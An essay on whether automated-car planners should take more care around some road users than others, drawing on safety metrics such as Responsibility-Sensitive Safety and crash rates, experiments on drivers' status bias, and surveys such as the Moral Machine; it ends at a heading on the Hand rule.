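# Whether Automated Cars Should Take More Care Around Some Vehicles and People Than Others

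## The boss's car, acceptable risk and uniform safety measures

An automated vehicle uses software to steer, brake and choose manoeuvres for at least part of a trip. The software's developers must decide how much room the vehicle leaves around other road users, including pedestrians and cyclists, and how fast it passes them. Safety engineers mostly require the same precautions in the same physical situation, no matter who is in the other vehicle or who owns it. Human drivers can show differential care, which means taking more precaution around some road users or property than around others in the same physical situation. Whether automated cars should do the same is a question for engineers, economists, philosophers and lawyers.

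Suppose a driver has to pass between a parked lorry and a car waiting in the next lane. The car belongs to the driver's boss, so the driver slows to walking pace. A minute later the driver reaches another lorry and a gap of the same width, beside a waiting car of the same model and age. This car belongs to a stranger, and the driver goes through without braking. At any given speed, a scrape was equally likely and would have done the same damage both times, but the driver accepted more risk the second time.

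Risk here means the probability of a harmful event multiplied by how bad the event would be, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a £500 scrape is a risk of 50 pence. Acceptable risk is the level that a person or a society is willing to allow for the sake of some benefit, such as getting somewhere. It is never zero, because any car being driven could crash, and it can't be measured with an instrument. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025) quotes the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, which ties unreasonable risk to "valid societal moral concepts", so society has to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites research by Liu and colleagues which suggests that people might tolerate a car four or five times as safe as a human driver, but would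 broadly accept only one about a hundred times as safe.

In an automated car, the planner is the part of the software that trades risk against benefit. It compares possible trajectories, each consisting of a path and the speed at every point along it, and picks the one with the lowest score. The formula that calculates this score, called a cost function, combines considerations such as lost time, discomfort and danger. A weight is the number that sets how much one consideration or one road user counts in the score.

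Weights alone can reproduce the driver's behaviour. Suppose that slowing down takes three seconds longer and cuts the chance of a scrape from two in 10,000 to one in 10,000, and that the cost function adds the seconds lost to the chance of a scrape times a weight. With a weight of 10,000, keeping speed scores 2 and slowing scores 4, so the car keeps its speed. With a weight of 50,000, the scores are 10 and 8, so the car slows. If the boss's car gets the high weight and the stranger's gets the low one, the automated car slows only for the boss's car, as the driver did, even though the physics is the same. Dragan (2018), in work on courteous automated cars, notes that a car's behaviour exposes the incentives in its cost function. In that work, adding a term for the trouble the car causes another driver makes it leave more space when it merges in front of a person.

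### Five reasons for extra care

At least five different reasons can lie behind the extra room, and everyday talk of "being careful" runs them together.

The physical risk is higher when the other party is easier to hurt or behaves unpredictably. A cyclist is hurt far more than a car occupant by a blow at the same speed, so the same chance of contact carries a larger harm. A child playing near the kerb or a driver drifting across the lane is hard to predict, which makes contact more likely. A driver who ignored these differences would underestimate the risk.

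An expensive car is a harder case. A collision bends its bumper no more than it would a cheaper car's, and nobody suffers a worse injury. But the repair costs more, and somebody has to pay for it whether or not the driver cares, so the loss is greater, though only financially.

Closeness and power can make a driver mind a collision more without making it more harmful to anyone in the other car. If that car belongs to the driver's sister, the damage, the injuries and the repair bill are the same as they would be with a stranger, but the driver minds more out of affection. Philosophers call this partiality, which means giving more weight to people because of one's own relationship to them. If the car belongs to the boss, the driver minds more because the boss has power over the driver, and a scrape could lead to awkwardness at work or a lost promotion. Those consequences may be real, but they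 affect the driver and don't add to the harm done to the boss.

On the road, several reasons for giving a car extra room can apply at once. Bosses may well own more expensive cars than their staff, which is why the case above keeps the model and age the same. A bystander on the pavement can see the extra room but not the reason for it.

### What uniform measures compute

A uniform safety measure counts the same physical event equally, regardless of who owns or occupies the other vehicle. Debates about automated cars rely heavily on three such measures.

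The simplest measure is time to collision, one of several long-standing measures that Fraade-Blanar and colleagues list. It is the distance between two road users on a collision course divided by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. A car doing 20 metres per second, 30 metres behind a car doing 15, closes at 5 metres per second and has a time to collision of six seconds. A planner can treat anything under some threshold as a warning. But if both cars do 20 metres per second, the gap is not shrinking, so the measure gives no finite time, whether the gap is 100 metres or two. A planner using only this measure would therefore get no warning about tailgating at a steady speed until the car in front brakes.

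Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, deals with exactly that situation. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, begin from the observation that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, boxed in on all sides, can do nothing about a neighbour who swerves into it. So they aim lower, at a car that never causes a crash, and they present the rules as a mathematical reading of the duty of care, the principle in tort law that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The first of their five common-sense rules is not to hit anyone from behind. For two cars in one lane driving the same way, it becomes a minimum distance:

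$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}} \right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, $a_{\text{accel}}$ is its maximum possible acceleration during that time, $b_{\min}$ is its minimum braking rate, and $b_{\max}$ is the assumed maximum braking rate of the front car. The small plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

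The formula assumes that the front car brakes as hard as the model allows. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers during the response time, when it has not yet reacted and may even be speeding up. The third term gives the distance it then needs to stop, braking only moderately from whatever speed it has reached. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers before it stops. For illustration, if both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is half a second, the rear car's acceleration is 2 metres per second squared, and braking is at least 5 for the rear car and at most 8 for the front one, the terms are 10, 0.25, 44.1 and 25 metres. The minimum distance is then 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 metres.

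If the gap falls below that figure, then once its response time is up the rear car must brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always follows this rule never hits the car ahead. Each dangerous spell starts from a safe gap and ends, without a collision, in another safe gap or at a standstill. The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than $b_{\max}$ or reverses.

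The calculation uses two speeds and four parameters but not the owner's name, so the answer is 29.35 metres whether the car ahead belongs to the boss or a stranger. The formula also makes no individual adjustment for unpredictability, which does change the physical risk. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out that planning for the worst case removes the need to estimate what other road users intend.

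The third measure compares a fleet's past rate of a given kind of crash, per million miles driven, with the rate for human drivers on similar roads. The robotaxi company Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, against a human benchmark of 3.77. That is 82% fewer, or about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo weights the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises it to allow for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police. It also publishes the data behind the comparison.

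### The value choices inside the numbers

None of these measures depends on who owns the other car. All of them depend on somebody's judgement about what matters.

The most basic of those judgements is what counts as harm. The distance formula in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety has no term for severity, so a dented bumper and a death are equally things to prevent. Waymo puts injuries first, arguing that owners can quickly repair the damage from low-speed bumps. It tracks property damage in its downloadable data but leaves it out of its headline comparison. In 41% of its reported collisions between vehicles or with objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour, and the company has no reliable human benchmark for these collisions. A scrape against the boss's car at walking pace, which the driver slowed down to avoid, would very likely fall into that group and so barely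 count in Waymo's comparison with human drivers.

Comparing crash rates also requires deciding which contacts count as crashes. Companies that run driverless cars must report contacts so slight that a human driver would never mention them. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, only 22% of 736 crashes met that test. Including the other 78% without counting similar contacts by human drivers would make any robotaxi look very unsafe.

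A safety measure also depends on whose harm it counts. Waymo publishes two versions of one statistic. Crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle are 82% below the human benchmark, and crashes in which one went off in the Waymo car itself are 95% below it. Both figures are correct, but a company that cared only about its passengers would quote the second. For injuries, Waymo uses the worst injury to anyone in the crash, which it says is to avoid focusing on the people in its own cars. As a result, a crash that injures four people counts once, the same as a crash that injures one.

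Safety measures also differ in how they treat fault. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety assigns blame to whoever failed to respond properly, while Waymo's comparison includes crashes regardless of blame. Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, prefer to count every crash. They imagine a robotaxi fleet that brakes so oddly that other drivers rear-end it twice as often as they rear-end human-driven cars. The fleet has made the road more dangerous, even though the other driver is at fault in each of those crashes.

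Even the cautious-looking parameters in the distance formula, such as the front car's assumed braking rate, depend on a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. In the example above, if the rear car allowed for a front car that could stop dead, the last term would vanish and the minimum distance would grow from 29 metres to 54. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that this would be safer but would make normal traffic impossible, and they want regulators to set reasonable values.

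### A lower total can hide a shifted risk

The most serious objection to a single total is that it can fall while somebody's risk goes up. Lowering one road user's risk by raising another's is called risk shifting, and a sum over everyone cannot reveal it. Koopman and Widen quote an example from the researcher Noah Goodall, in which automated vehicles kill 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. This saves a net 900 lives, but Goodall doubts that people would accept it. In one of Koopman and Widen's own examples, total deaths halve, but every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death comes from an automated car rolling through a stop sign.

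Koopman and Widen admit that such outcomes are too specific to be likely, but they use the examples to show that if anyone would reject these outcomes, the total cannot be all that people care about. They therefore treat a lower total than human drivers achieve as necessary but not enough. The German government's ethics commission called this lower total a positive balance of risks in 2017. Koopman and Widen also require, among other conditions, no net shift of risk onto disadvantaged or vulnerable groups and almost no driving that would count as negligent in a human.

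In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman proposes setting a separate threshold for each safety concern and requiring a car to pass them all. He rejects even a single score with corrected weights, such as one that counts a pedestrian's death double. Whatever the weights, a large enough gain for passengers could offset any loss for pedestrians, and one group's safety concerns could override another's. He compares the concerns to the needs of a person in a sealed room, who requires both air and water and cannot make up for a lack of one with more of the other.

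Waymo's injury crash data do not suggest that its passengers have gained safety at the expense of people outside the car. Compared with the human benchmark, its cars had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. But the pedestrian figure rests on seven crashes, compared with 93 expected from the benchmark. That is enough to show a large overall fall, but far too few crashes to draw conclusions about children, road workers or people with darker skin, who are among the groups Koopman and Widen have in mind. Deaths are rarer still. American drivers cause roughly one for every 74 million miles, so about four would be expected over Waymo's whole mileage at the national average.

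Koopman and Widen's objection concerns harm that accumulates on vulnerable people, but the driver in the boss's car case favours someone powerful. On an open road, giving the boss's car extra room takes a few seconds. In a narrow street with a cyclist on the other side, the extra half-metre beside the boss's car reduces the cyclist's room and shifts risk to the cyclist. The combined risk to both might hardly change.

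### Good driving with no safety stakes

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, several of whom work at Waymo, address the limits of safety measures differently. They propose a concept called "Drivership", in which good driving means meeting the expectations road users have of one another, including some that don't directly concern injury. They call conduct safety-centric if it directly affects the chance of an injury, and socially aware if it has no clear safety stakes. Pulling in ahead of someone with enough room but little to spare is an example of the second kind, and may seem normal in one city but rude in another.

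Safety takes priority over courtesy in the scheme, so a discourteous manoeuvre may still be good driving if it is safe, but an unsafe one never is, however courteous. Discourtesy alone is not a sign that a car is dangerous, and the paper recommends that engineers distinguish it from safety failures when they review what a car did.

Extra room for the boss's car does not seem to fit this category, even though it is a gesture with no safety stakes. The scheme separates what people expect others to do, from past experience, from what they believe others ought to do, and it is based on the second. Many people expect speeding, for example, without thinking it right. Beliefs about what others ought to do must also be mutual. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's idea of principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and on John Rawls's thought experiment in which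 people choose rules without knowing their own place in society. A rule of leaving everyone a little more room than safety requires could pass such a test, but leaving it only for one's boss would be a strange rule to choose for someone who did not know whether they would be a boss.

Drivership is not ready for use as a yardstick. The Drivership paper surveys dozens of definitions of good driving, which include "courteous", "assertive" and "fuel-efficient", and finds no agreement on which qualities are best. There is no agreed way to measure tact yet, and the tools the paper cites mostly concern avoiding collisions, such as models of how quickly an attentive, sober human would react, or the "careful and competent driver" model in United Nations rules on lane-keeping systems.

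### The reply: one measure can be checked

Defenders of uniform measures can reasonably answer much of this by saying that outsiders can check them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had three goals for their model, which were that it should match how people read the law, avoid blocking traffic and be efficient to check. The rear car works out its duty towards each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest result, so a proof about two cars also holds on a crowded road. Others have since taken up the checking. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) restates the rules as formal models and gives separate safety theorems for cars driving in the same direction and cars driving towards each other. Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who worked with Ford on the ethics of automated driving, reached a similar conclusion from the law. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he says that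 the duty of care a car owes to all road users comes down to a few simple rules, such as a safe following distance and a prudent speed, which engineers can write as requirements.

Crash rates have the same advantage in a rougher form. The IIHS researchers needed Waymo's mileage figures but applied their own definition of a crash. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, they found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, a rate 68% lower, Smart Cities Dive reports. Waymo's own analysis counts different things and finds a gap of a different size, but it also finds a lower rate for its cars. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of American state road-safety offices, responded that people should judge these cars by consistent data over millions of miles and not by "a single viral video". He has a point, because without a common measure people would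 judge the cars by the worst footage.

But this reply is stronger against vague appeals to context than against Koopman and Widen. They object to adding different groups' crashes into one total, not to measuring safety with numbers. Given enough miles, the rate of crashes involving pedestrians is as easy to audit as the rate for everyone, and a separate threshold for each group would still be a uniform rule that any outsider could apply.

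The reply has less force against the driver in the narrow gap than it first seems to, because a minimum distance sets only a lower limit. A car that always gives the boss's car two metres more room than a stranger's will still pass inspection if it never comes closer to either than the formula allows. To detect the difference, an inspector would have to compare how much room beyond the minimum the car leaves for different road users, and neither the distance formula nor the crash rate requires a record of that.

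## How people's care varies with who is in the other vehicle

Since the 1960s, psychologists have compared how drivers treat different cars, mostly by blocking the road and timing how long the driver stuck behind takes to honk. Later researchers measured behavior that matters more for safety, such as following distance and whether drivers stop for a pedestrian. Others have asked people what an automated car ought to do, and the answers depend heavily on how researchers ask the question.

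### Honking at expensive and cheap cars

In the best-known of these experiments, the psychologists Anthony Doob and Alan Gross had a driver stay stopped at a traffic light after it turned green, sometimes in a new luxury car and sometimes in an older one. The car moved off after 15 seconds, or sooner if the driver behind honked twice. In the part of the original 1968 paper reprinted in Kaswell's *Honking, Without and With a Rifle* (2017), 47% of drivers honked twice at the older car and 19% at the luxury one. PsyBlog's *The Honking Experiment* reports that 84% honked at least once at the older car and 50% at the luxury one.

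Doob and Gross warned against reading much into the second honk, because only drivers who had already honked could honk again. Of those drivers, 56% honked again at the older car and 39% at the luxury one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The type of car had a clearer effect on whether drivers honked at all.

Doob and Gross wrote that they blocked 82 drivers, 56 men and 26 women, but *Driver Aggression as a Function of Status Concurrence* (Jann, 2002) gives the sample size as 74. The reported percentages of drivers who honked don't fit any division of 82 drivers between the two cars, but they fit 74 exactly if 32 of 38 honked at the older car and 18 of 36 at the luxury one. Doob and Gross therefore seem to have blocked 82 drivers and analysed 74.

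Other researchers have repeated the experiment with mixed results, reviewed in *Social Status and Peer-Punishment* (Jann and Coutts, 2017). In *Honking at the Intersection*, Deaux (1971) again found more aggression towards the cheaper car, but the difference was not statistically significant. Deaux also varied the sex of the person blocking the road, and drivers honked more at women. Two years later, also in the United States, Lawrence Chase and Norbert Mills found instead that drivers honked significantly sooner at the higher-status car.

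Bochner's Australian study, *Inhibition of horn-sounding as a function of frustator's status and sex*, found no effect of status and, contrary to Deaux, less aggression towards women. But Bochner tested only 30 drivers, too few to detect anything except a large effect, and signalled status in a way that Jann calls rather unconventional.

In a 2004 Japanese experiment, Yazawa varied both the price of the car and whether it had a beginner's sticker. Without the sticker, drivers were more patient with the high-status car, as they had been in 1968. According to the abstract, reprinted in Discover's *What's worse than a new driver*, the sticker made drivers wait longer before honking at the low-status car but honk sooner at the high-status one. Perhaps people forgive a beginner in a cheap car and resent one whose car is better than theirs, though Yazawa measured only the honking.

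In McGarva and Steiner's *Provoked driver aggression and status* (2000), students in North Dakota drove their own cars with an experimenter beside them. At a stop sign, a man in a high- or low-status vehicle honked and gestured at them. The researchers recorded the students' responses, including how hard they accelerated, whether they gestured back and how long they honked. The students responded more aggressively to the low-status vehicle.

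### Status or similarity

Ben Jann and Elisabeth Coutts suggested that the disagreement might arise because earlier studies had compared the status of only one of the two cars. Doob and Gross varied the car in front but did not report the status of the cars behind. In Germany in 1996, Andreas Diekmann and colleagues blocked 57 drivers with a single lower-middle-class car and found that drivers of higher-status cars honked sooner, although drivers in the lowest class were also fairly quick. Neither design can show whether drivers respond to the status of one car or to the gap between the two.

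Jann and Coutts recorded the status of both the blocking car and the vehicle behind it. On two Saturday mornings in Bern in 1995, they blocked a traffic light with a new black Audi A6 on the first and a six-year-old Volkswagen Golf on the second. Observers in the car timed how long the driver behind took to honk and put that driver's vehicle into one of three status classes. In Zurich in 2005, either a new 64,000-franc BMW or a ten-year-old Golf blocked a one-way street at an angle. Cameras hidden under clothing in the back of the car and in a hedge filmed the scene, and a car expert later used the footage to work out each blocked vehicle's make, age and price. The Bern experiment produced 123 usable cases and the Zurich experiment 106.

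Jann and Coutts analysed the hazard rate, which is the chance that a driver who has not yet honked will do so at the next moment. This let them include drivers who never honked, such as the 26 in Bern who were still silent when the 12-second green light ended. Each step of difference between the two cars' status classes raised the rate by 42% in Bern and 45% in Zurich, so a driver two classes away from the blocking car was about twice as likely to honk at any given moment as a driver in the same class. Jann and Coutts estimate that in Zurich, about 20% of drivers of high-status cars honked at the BMW within ten seconds, compared with more than 60% of drivers of low-status cars.

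The conflicting replications could all be right if drivers are more patient with people who seem similar to themselves. Drivers in a wealthy district would then honk more at a cheap car, and drivers in an area where most cars are cheap would honk more at an expensive one. Nobody can check this against the older experiments, because the researchers did not report what the blocked drivers were driving.

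The direction of the gap is less certain. When Jann and Coutts sorted cars by class, the effect came almost entirely from cheaper cars stuck behind expensive ones, the opposite of what one would expect if people took out their anger on people of lower status. When they used the cars' prices instead, the effect appeared whether the car behind was the cheaper or the more expensive one.

The experiments showed little sign that drivers simply defer to expensive cars. After the status gap between the two cars was allowed for, drivers were somewhat slower to honk at the high-status one in three of the analyses, but the difference was statistically significant in only one. Weather could have hidden some deference in Bern, because the Audi was used on the warmer of the two Saturdays and other experiments have found that heat makes drivers honk sooner. In Zurich, the blocking driver's sex made more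 difference than one step of status, with a woman at the wheel roughly halving the rate of honking.

Jann and Coutts doubt that their results carry over to relationships in which one person has power over the other. Their drivers were strangers, and the car indicated only its owner's social group. They note that people behave differently at work. In an American survey by the sociologist Sloan, employees were more likely to express anger towards their subordinates than towards their supervisors. PsyBlog compares the restraint that Doob and Gross found with not telling one's boss what one really thinks, but the comparison is limited because a stranger in a luxury car does not have a boss's power over the other driver.

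### From honking to collision risk

Honking irritates people, but a driver who refrains from it doesn't leave anyone more room. Experiments on overtaking, following distance and giving way are more relevant to the risk of a collision.

Nicolas Guéguen and colleagues studied overtaking on a rural road in Brittany. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Why We Pass Some Cars, Follow Others*, two men took turns driving a Volvo worth about $58,500 and a 15-year-old Renault worth about $1,100. They never exceeded the 70 km/h limit, on a stretch where most people drove 10 to 20 km/h above it. Drivers were less likely to overtake the Volvo than the Renault. The researchers suggest that people conform to the behaviour of someone of high status. But drivers may also have assumed that the old Renault could go no faster, whereas the Volvo might speed up while they were alongside it,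 which would be a sensible reason to stay behind it regardless of its owner's status.

Following distance is a better match for the boss's car, because drivers choose how much room to leave. In *Following slower drivers* (Stephens and Groeger, 2014), people drove through a simulated neighbourhood and got held up behind slow vehicles. The vehicle ahead was a car with or without a learner's marking in one experiment, and an ambulance or a work van of the same size in the other. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Higher Status People Are Meaner Drivers*, participants rated their anger from 1 to 5 as they drove, while the researchers tracked heart rate, speed and tailgating.

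The participants followed the learner dangerously closely but left more room behind a similar car without the learner marking. They also left more room behind the ambulance than behind the van. They were also angrier with the learner even when another road user had clearly forced the learner's car to slow down, and less angry with an ambulance than with a van that slowed for no apparent reason.

The treatment of learners is backwards as a response to physical risk. A novice is more likely to brake without warning, so a driver following one has good reason to leave a larger gap. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety would at least require the same minimum distance behind both cars. The result is also hard to reconcile with Yazawa's, in which drivers were more patient with a cheap car when it had a beginner's sticker. The two experiments differ in country, method and what they measured, so they do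 not show which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

Stephens and Groeger treat the ambulance as a high-status vehicle, but drivers may also have left extra room behind it because they expected it to stop suddenly or thought of a patient inside. Because the participants were already annoyed at being stuck, the experiment is better evidence of how much anger reduces ordinary caution behind different vehicles than of whether calm drivers give anyone extra room.

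McNabb, Kuzel and Gray (2017), in *I’ll Show You the Way*, found that 16 students drove more riskily through a simulated city when following a friend than when following spoken directions from a navigation system. The "friend" was a blue car, and the students had to imagine that its driver was a friend who knew the way. On both drives, a pedestrian stepped onto a crossing just as the student was about to turn right.

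With the navigation system, 44% of the students waited for the pedestrian. When following the friend, none did, and they took the turn at an average of 21.7 miles per hour instead of 13.2. Over the whole drive they also went faster, changed lanes more quickly and kept shorter gaps to vehicles ahead. They weren't copying the friend, because the friend's blue car obeyed the traffic laws and never met the pedestrian. McNabb and colleagues think the students were afraid of getting lost.

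That explanation has little to do with friendship. The experiment had no drive in which students followed a stranger who knew the way, so it cannot separate the effect of a personal tie from that of needing to keep up. The students also seem to have driven boldly throughout, since all of them turned in front of an oncoming car and went through a yellow light whether or not they were following a friend. McNabb and colleagues argue that people readily trade safety for convenience on real roads as well. Whatever the students' motive, concentrating on the car they were following made them less careful around the pedestrian and put that person at risk.

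The clearest evidence that care can depend on who the other person is comes from a study at two pedestrian crossings in the Las Vegas area. Courtney Coughenour, a public health researcher, and colleagues recruited a black woman, a white woman, a black man and a white man, and dressed them in matching red T-shirts. Each volunteer stepped off the kerb to show they meant to cross, tried to make eye contact with the approaching driver, and walked on only when sure the car was stopping. MinnPost reports that only 28% of 461 drivers yielded. Drivers yielded 31% of the time for the women and for the white volunteers, but 24% to 25% for the men and for the black volunteers.

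Neither physical risk nor the law explains the racial gap, since black and white pedestrians are equally easy to injure and drivers were required to yield to both. But the study used only one volunteer for each combination of race and sex, so a difference in how one man walked or caught a driver's eye could look like a difference between groups. Chance is a less likely explanation because earlier field experiments in Portland and Las Vegas also found that drivers more often failed to yield to black pedestrians. Coughenour and colleagues suggest that such bias may contribute to the difference in pedestrian death rates, which are 2.99 a year per 100,000 black Americans and 1.83 per 100,000 white Americans.

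The best predictor of whether a driver stopped was the price of the driver's car. Every extra $1,000 lowered the odds of yielding by 3%. If that holds across the whole price range, the odds would be about 60% lower for a car worth $30,000 more. For example, if one in three drivers of the cheaper car stopped, only about one in six drivers of the more expensive car would. Streetsblog NYC's *Wealthier Motorists More Likely to Drive Like Reckless Jerks* (2013) describes similar behaviour at four-way junctions, where about 12.5% of all drivers cut in front of others who had the right of way, compared with 30% of those in the highest-status cars.

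Those differences concern who is driving, so they aren't evidence of how people treat expensive cars. They complicate the honking experiments, because drivers of expensive cars may be more impatient. An experimenter who blocks a road in a rich neighbourhood changes both the likely status gap and the kind of driver waiting behind. The differences also matter for training an automated car to copy people, since its behaviour will depend on which people it copies.

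Most of this work does not separate the effects of price, status and anger. An expensive car suggests a high-status owner, but it also costs more to repair, a difference that insurers can measure in claims. Fear of a repair bill might well explain why drivers hesitate to overtake a luxury car, but it cannot explain why they refrain from honking at one. Many of the researchers also began by holding drivers up, so they measured how far drivers restrain their irritation, whereas a driver squeezing past the boss's waiting car may not be irritated at all.

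None of these experiments put the driver's own employer, relative or neighbour in the other vehicle. The closest case is the imaginary friend in the blue car, but that friend was leading the way. The studies make it plausible that drivers take account of who owns a car, but they don't measure how much extra room drivers would give a boss.

### What people would buy and what they call moral

People can misjudge how status affects their own driving. Doob and Gross also asked people which car they would honk at, and more of them chose the high-status one, the reverse of what drivers did on the road. PsyBlog asked its readers a similar question about an old Ford and a new Porsche, and 781 of the 1,313 who answered thought they would be more likely to honk at the Porsche.

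Researchers can use surveys about automated cars to ask what a car should do as well as what a person would do. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys of Americans about crashes in which somebody must die. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But in the second, average approval of the sacrifice was only 23% when it would save a single pedestrian.

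In the third survey, participants imagined riding in the car with another person, in particular a family member, and rated how moral it would be to sacrifice themselves and their companion to save a larger number of pedestrians. They rated the sacrifice as less moral than when they imagined riding alone, but their average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale (95% confidence interval: 54 to 66 out of 100).

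The same participants approved of a car that would sacrifice its passengers, but said they were more likely to buy one that would protect them. The median likelihood of buying was 19 out of 100 for a car that would sacrifice the participant and their relative, and 50 for one that would protect its passengers even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians.

Bonnefon and colleagues found the same split in a fourth survey, which asked people to divide 100 points among several ways of programming a car. An algorithm that killed its own passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for participants' willingness to buy it. If the algorithm instead saved the ten by swerving into a pedestrian, participants were significantly more willing to buy it. Both algorithms killed one person, so the prospect of a death inside their own car put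 buyers off.

Researchers describe a social dilemma in which everybody may be better off if all cars minimise deaths, but each buyer is tempted to own a car that protects its passengers while other people buy the self-sacrificing kind. People can sincerely approve of one kind of car and want to buy the other, because they judge morality as outsiders but picture themselves and their families inside when deciding what to buy.

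A law requiring everyone to buy the same kind of car would remove that temptation, but participants did not want one. In the sixth survey, Bonnefon and colleagues asked people to imagine riding alone, with a family member or with their own child. Average support for regulation stayed below the midpoint even when participants imagined riding alone, with only their own life at stake against those of ten pedestrians. The median likelihood of buying a car fell from 59 without such a regulation to 21 with it. The researchers conclude that a rule meant to save lives could increase deaths by delaying the adoption of safer cars.

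These surveys measured partiality towards people inside the participant's own car and did not ask how the car should treat a relative in the next lane. Participants in some conditions imagined a coworker as their companion, and they still considered it more moral to save the larger number. But a choice in which a coworker would die beside them differs greatly from one in which the car might scratch their boss's paintwork. The outcomes in the scenarios were also certain, as Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge. In ordinary traffic, a car deals with small chances of harm, and most of the time nobody gets hurt whichever choice it makes.

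### Forced choices and equal treatment

The largest survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website built by Rahwan and colleagues that recorded almost 40 million decisions. Participants saw an automated car about to crash on a two-lane road and chose who would live by deciding whether it should stay in its lane or swerve. Scimex's *Moral decisions for driverless cars* summarises the results, which were published in 2018. Participants generally preferred to save more people rather than fewer, younger people rather than older people, and humans rather than animals. Those from countries with greater income inequality were more likely to take social status into account.

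The study's design makes it hard to know whether people in those countries want cars to protect the rich. Participants had to pick one of two outcomes and could not answer that status should be ignored. Suppose 80 people out of 100 think status should make no difference, while the other 20 favour whoever has more of it. Shown two people who differ only in status, the 80 must still choose one, so they split evenly, 40 each way. The 20 all choose the high-status person. The tally is 60 to 40 in favour of high status, even though 80 of the 100 think status shouldn't count.

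The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people prefer equal treatment when it is one of the answers. The preferences in the Moral Machine may still be real, since a person can think that a car should ignore status and still lean towards sparing an executive when forced to choose. So a forced choice shows which way people lean, but not whether they want a car to act on that leaning.

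In normal driving, a planner can nearly always leave the same room beside two cars of the same size, so someone asked how a car should pass the boss and a stranger doesn't have to choose who gets hit. This weakens the objection, which a defender of forced choices could raise, that equal treatment is an easy way out. The objection is fair for crashes with only two possible outcomes, where somebody gets hit whatever the survey offers and declining to choose saves no one. Even then, a car could choose without using status, for instance by always braking in its lane.

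Large online surveys have other weaknesses. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Scimex that he had answered the Moral Machine survey by trying to kill as many people as possible, and that as far as he knew nobody had removed his answers. He also warned that people may act differently in the heat of the moment than they say they would. This second problem is partly an advantage for automated cars, since engineers may want to know what people think is right after time to think.

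*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews about ordinary manoeuvres rather than fatal crashes. The 18 people interviewed were experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and six from industry. They first explained in their own words what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre and which moral aspects matter, rather than choosing between fixed outcomes. The researchers sorted their reasons into 13 categories, including safety, compliance with the rules, efficiency, comfort and fairness.

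The experts discussed equal treatment under the heading of fairness. One, who works on public perception and the ethics of automated vehicles, said cars must treat all road users equally regardless of their financial status or social identity. Another wanted safety features to be available to everyone, not only buyers of premium cars. A third worried that lanes reserved for automated cars would shut out people who could not afford one. Under other headings, the experts wanted cars to be courteous and to avoid manoeuvres that look threatening. One also thought a car should take account of its passengers' wishes, such as getting home sooner.

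The experts then watched a video of a common driving conflict. A commuter in an automated car will be on time for an important meeting only if the car keeps its speed. The car is approaching a cyclist travelling half as fast, and double yellow lines forbid crossing into the other lane, which is empty. The experts consistently put safety first but were more flexible about the traffic rule. Suryana and colleagues conclude that a car may sometimes depart from the letter of the law if following it would undermine something more important, as long as the departure is justified and limited.

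Eighteen interviews can show which reasons experts think of, but not how many people share them. The wording also matters, because asking about "moral aspects" prompts people to talk about fairness, much as asking about buying a car prompts them to think of their families. None of the 18 experts had to weigh equal treatment against the interests of a relative or employer, or against the high cost of a repair.

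The experts' answers also leave open what equal treatment requires. They wanted everyone to be treated equally, but they also wanted extra room for vulnerable road users such as cyclists, and still more where something blocks the view. These views are consistent if equality means that nobody should face more risk because of who they are. A cyclist needs more space than a lorry to be equally safe, so a car that left a metre beside each would expose the cyclist to more risk.

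## Why a costlier car can call for more care

An expensive car costs more to repair, so anyone trying to keep the total cost of accidents down should take more care not to scrape it. Lawyers and economists have a standard way to work out how much more care to take, which comes from an American case about a sunken barge.

### The Hand rule

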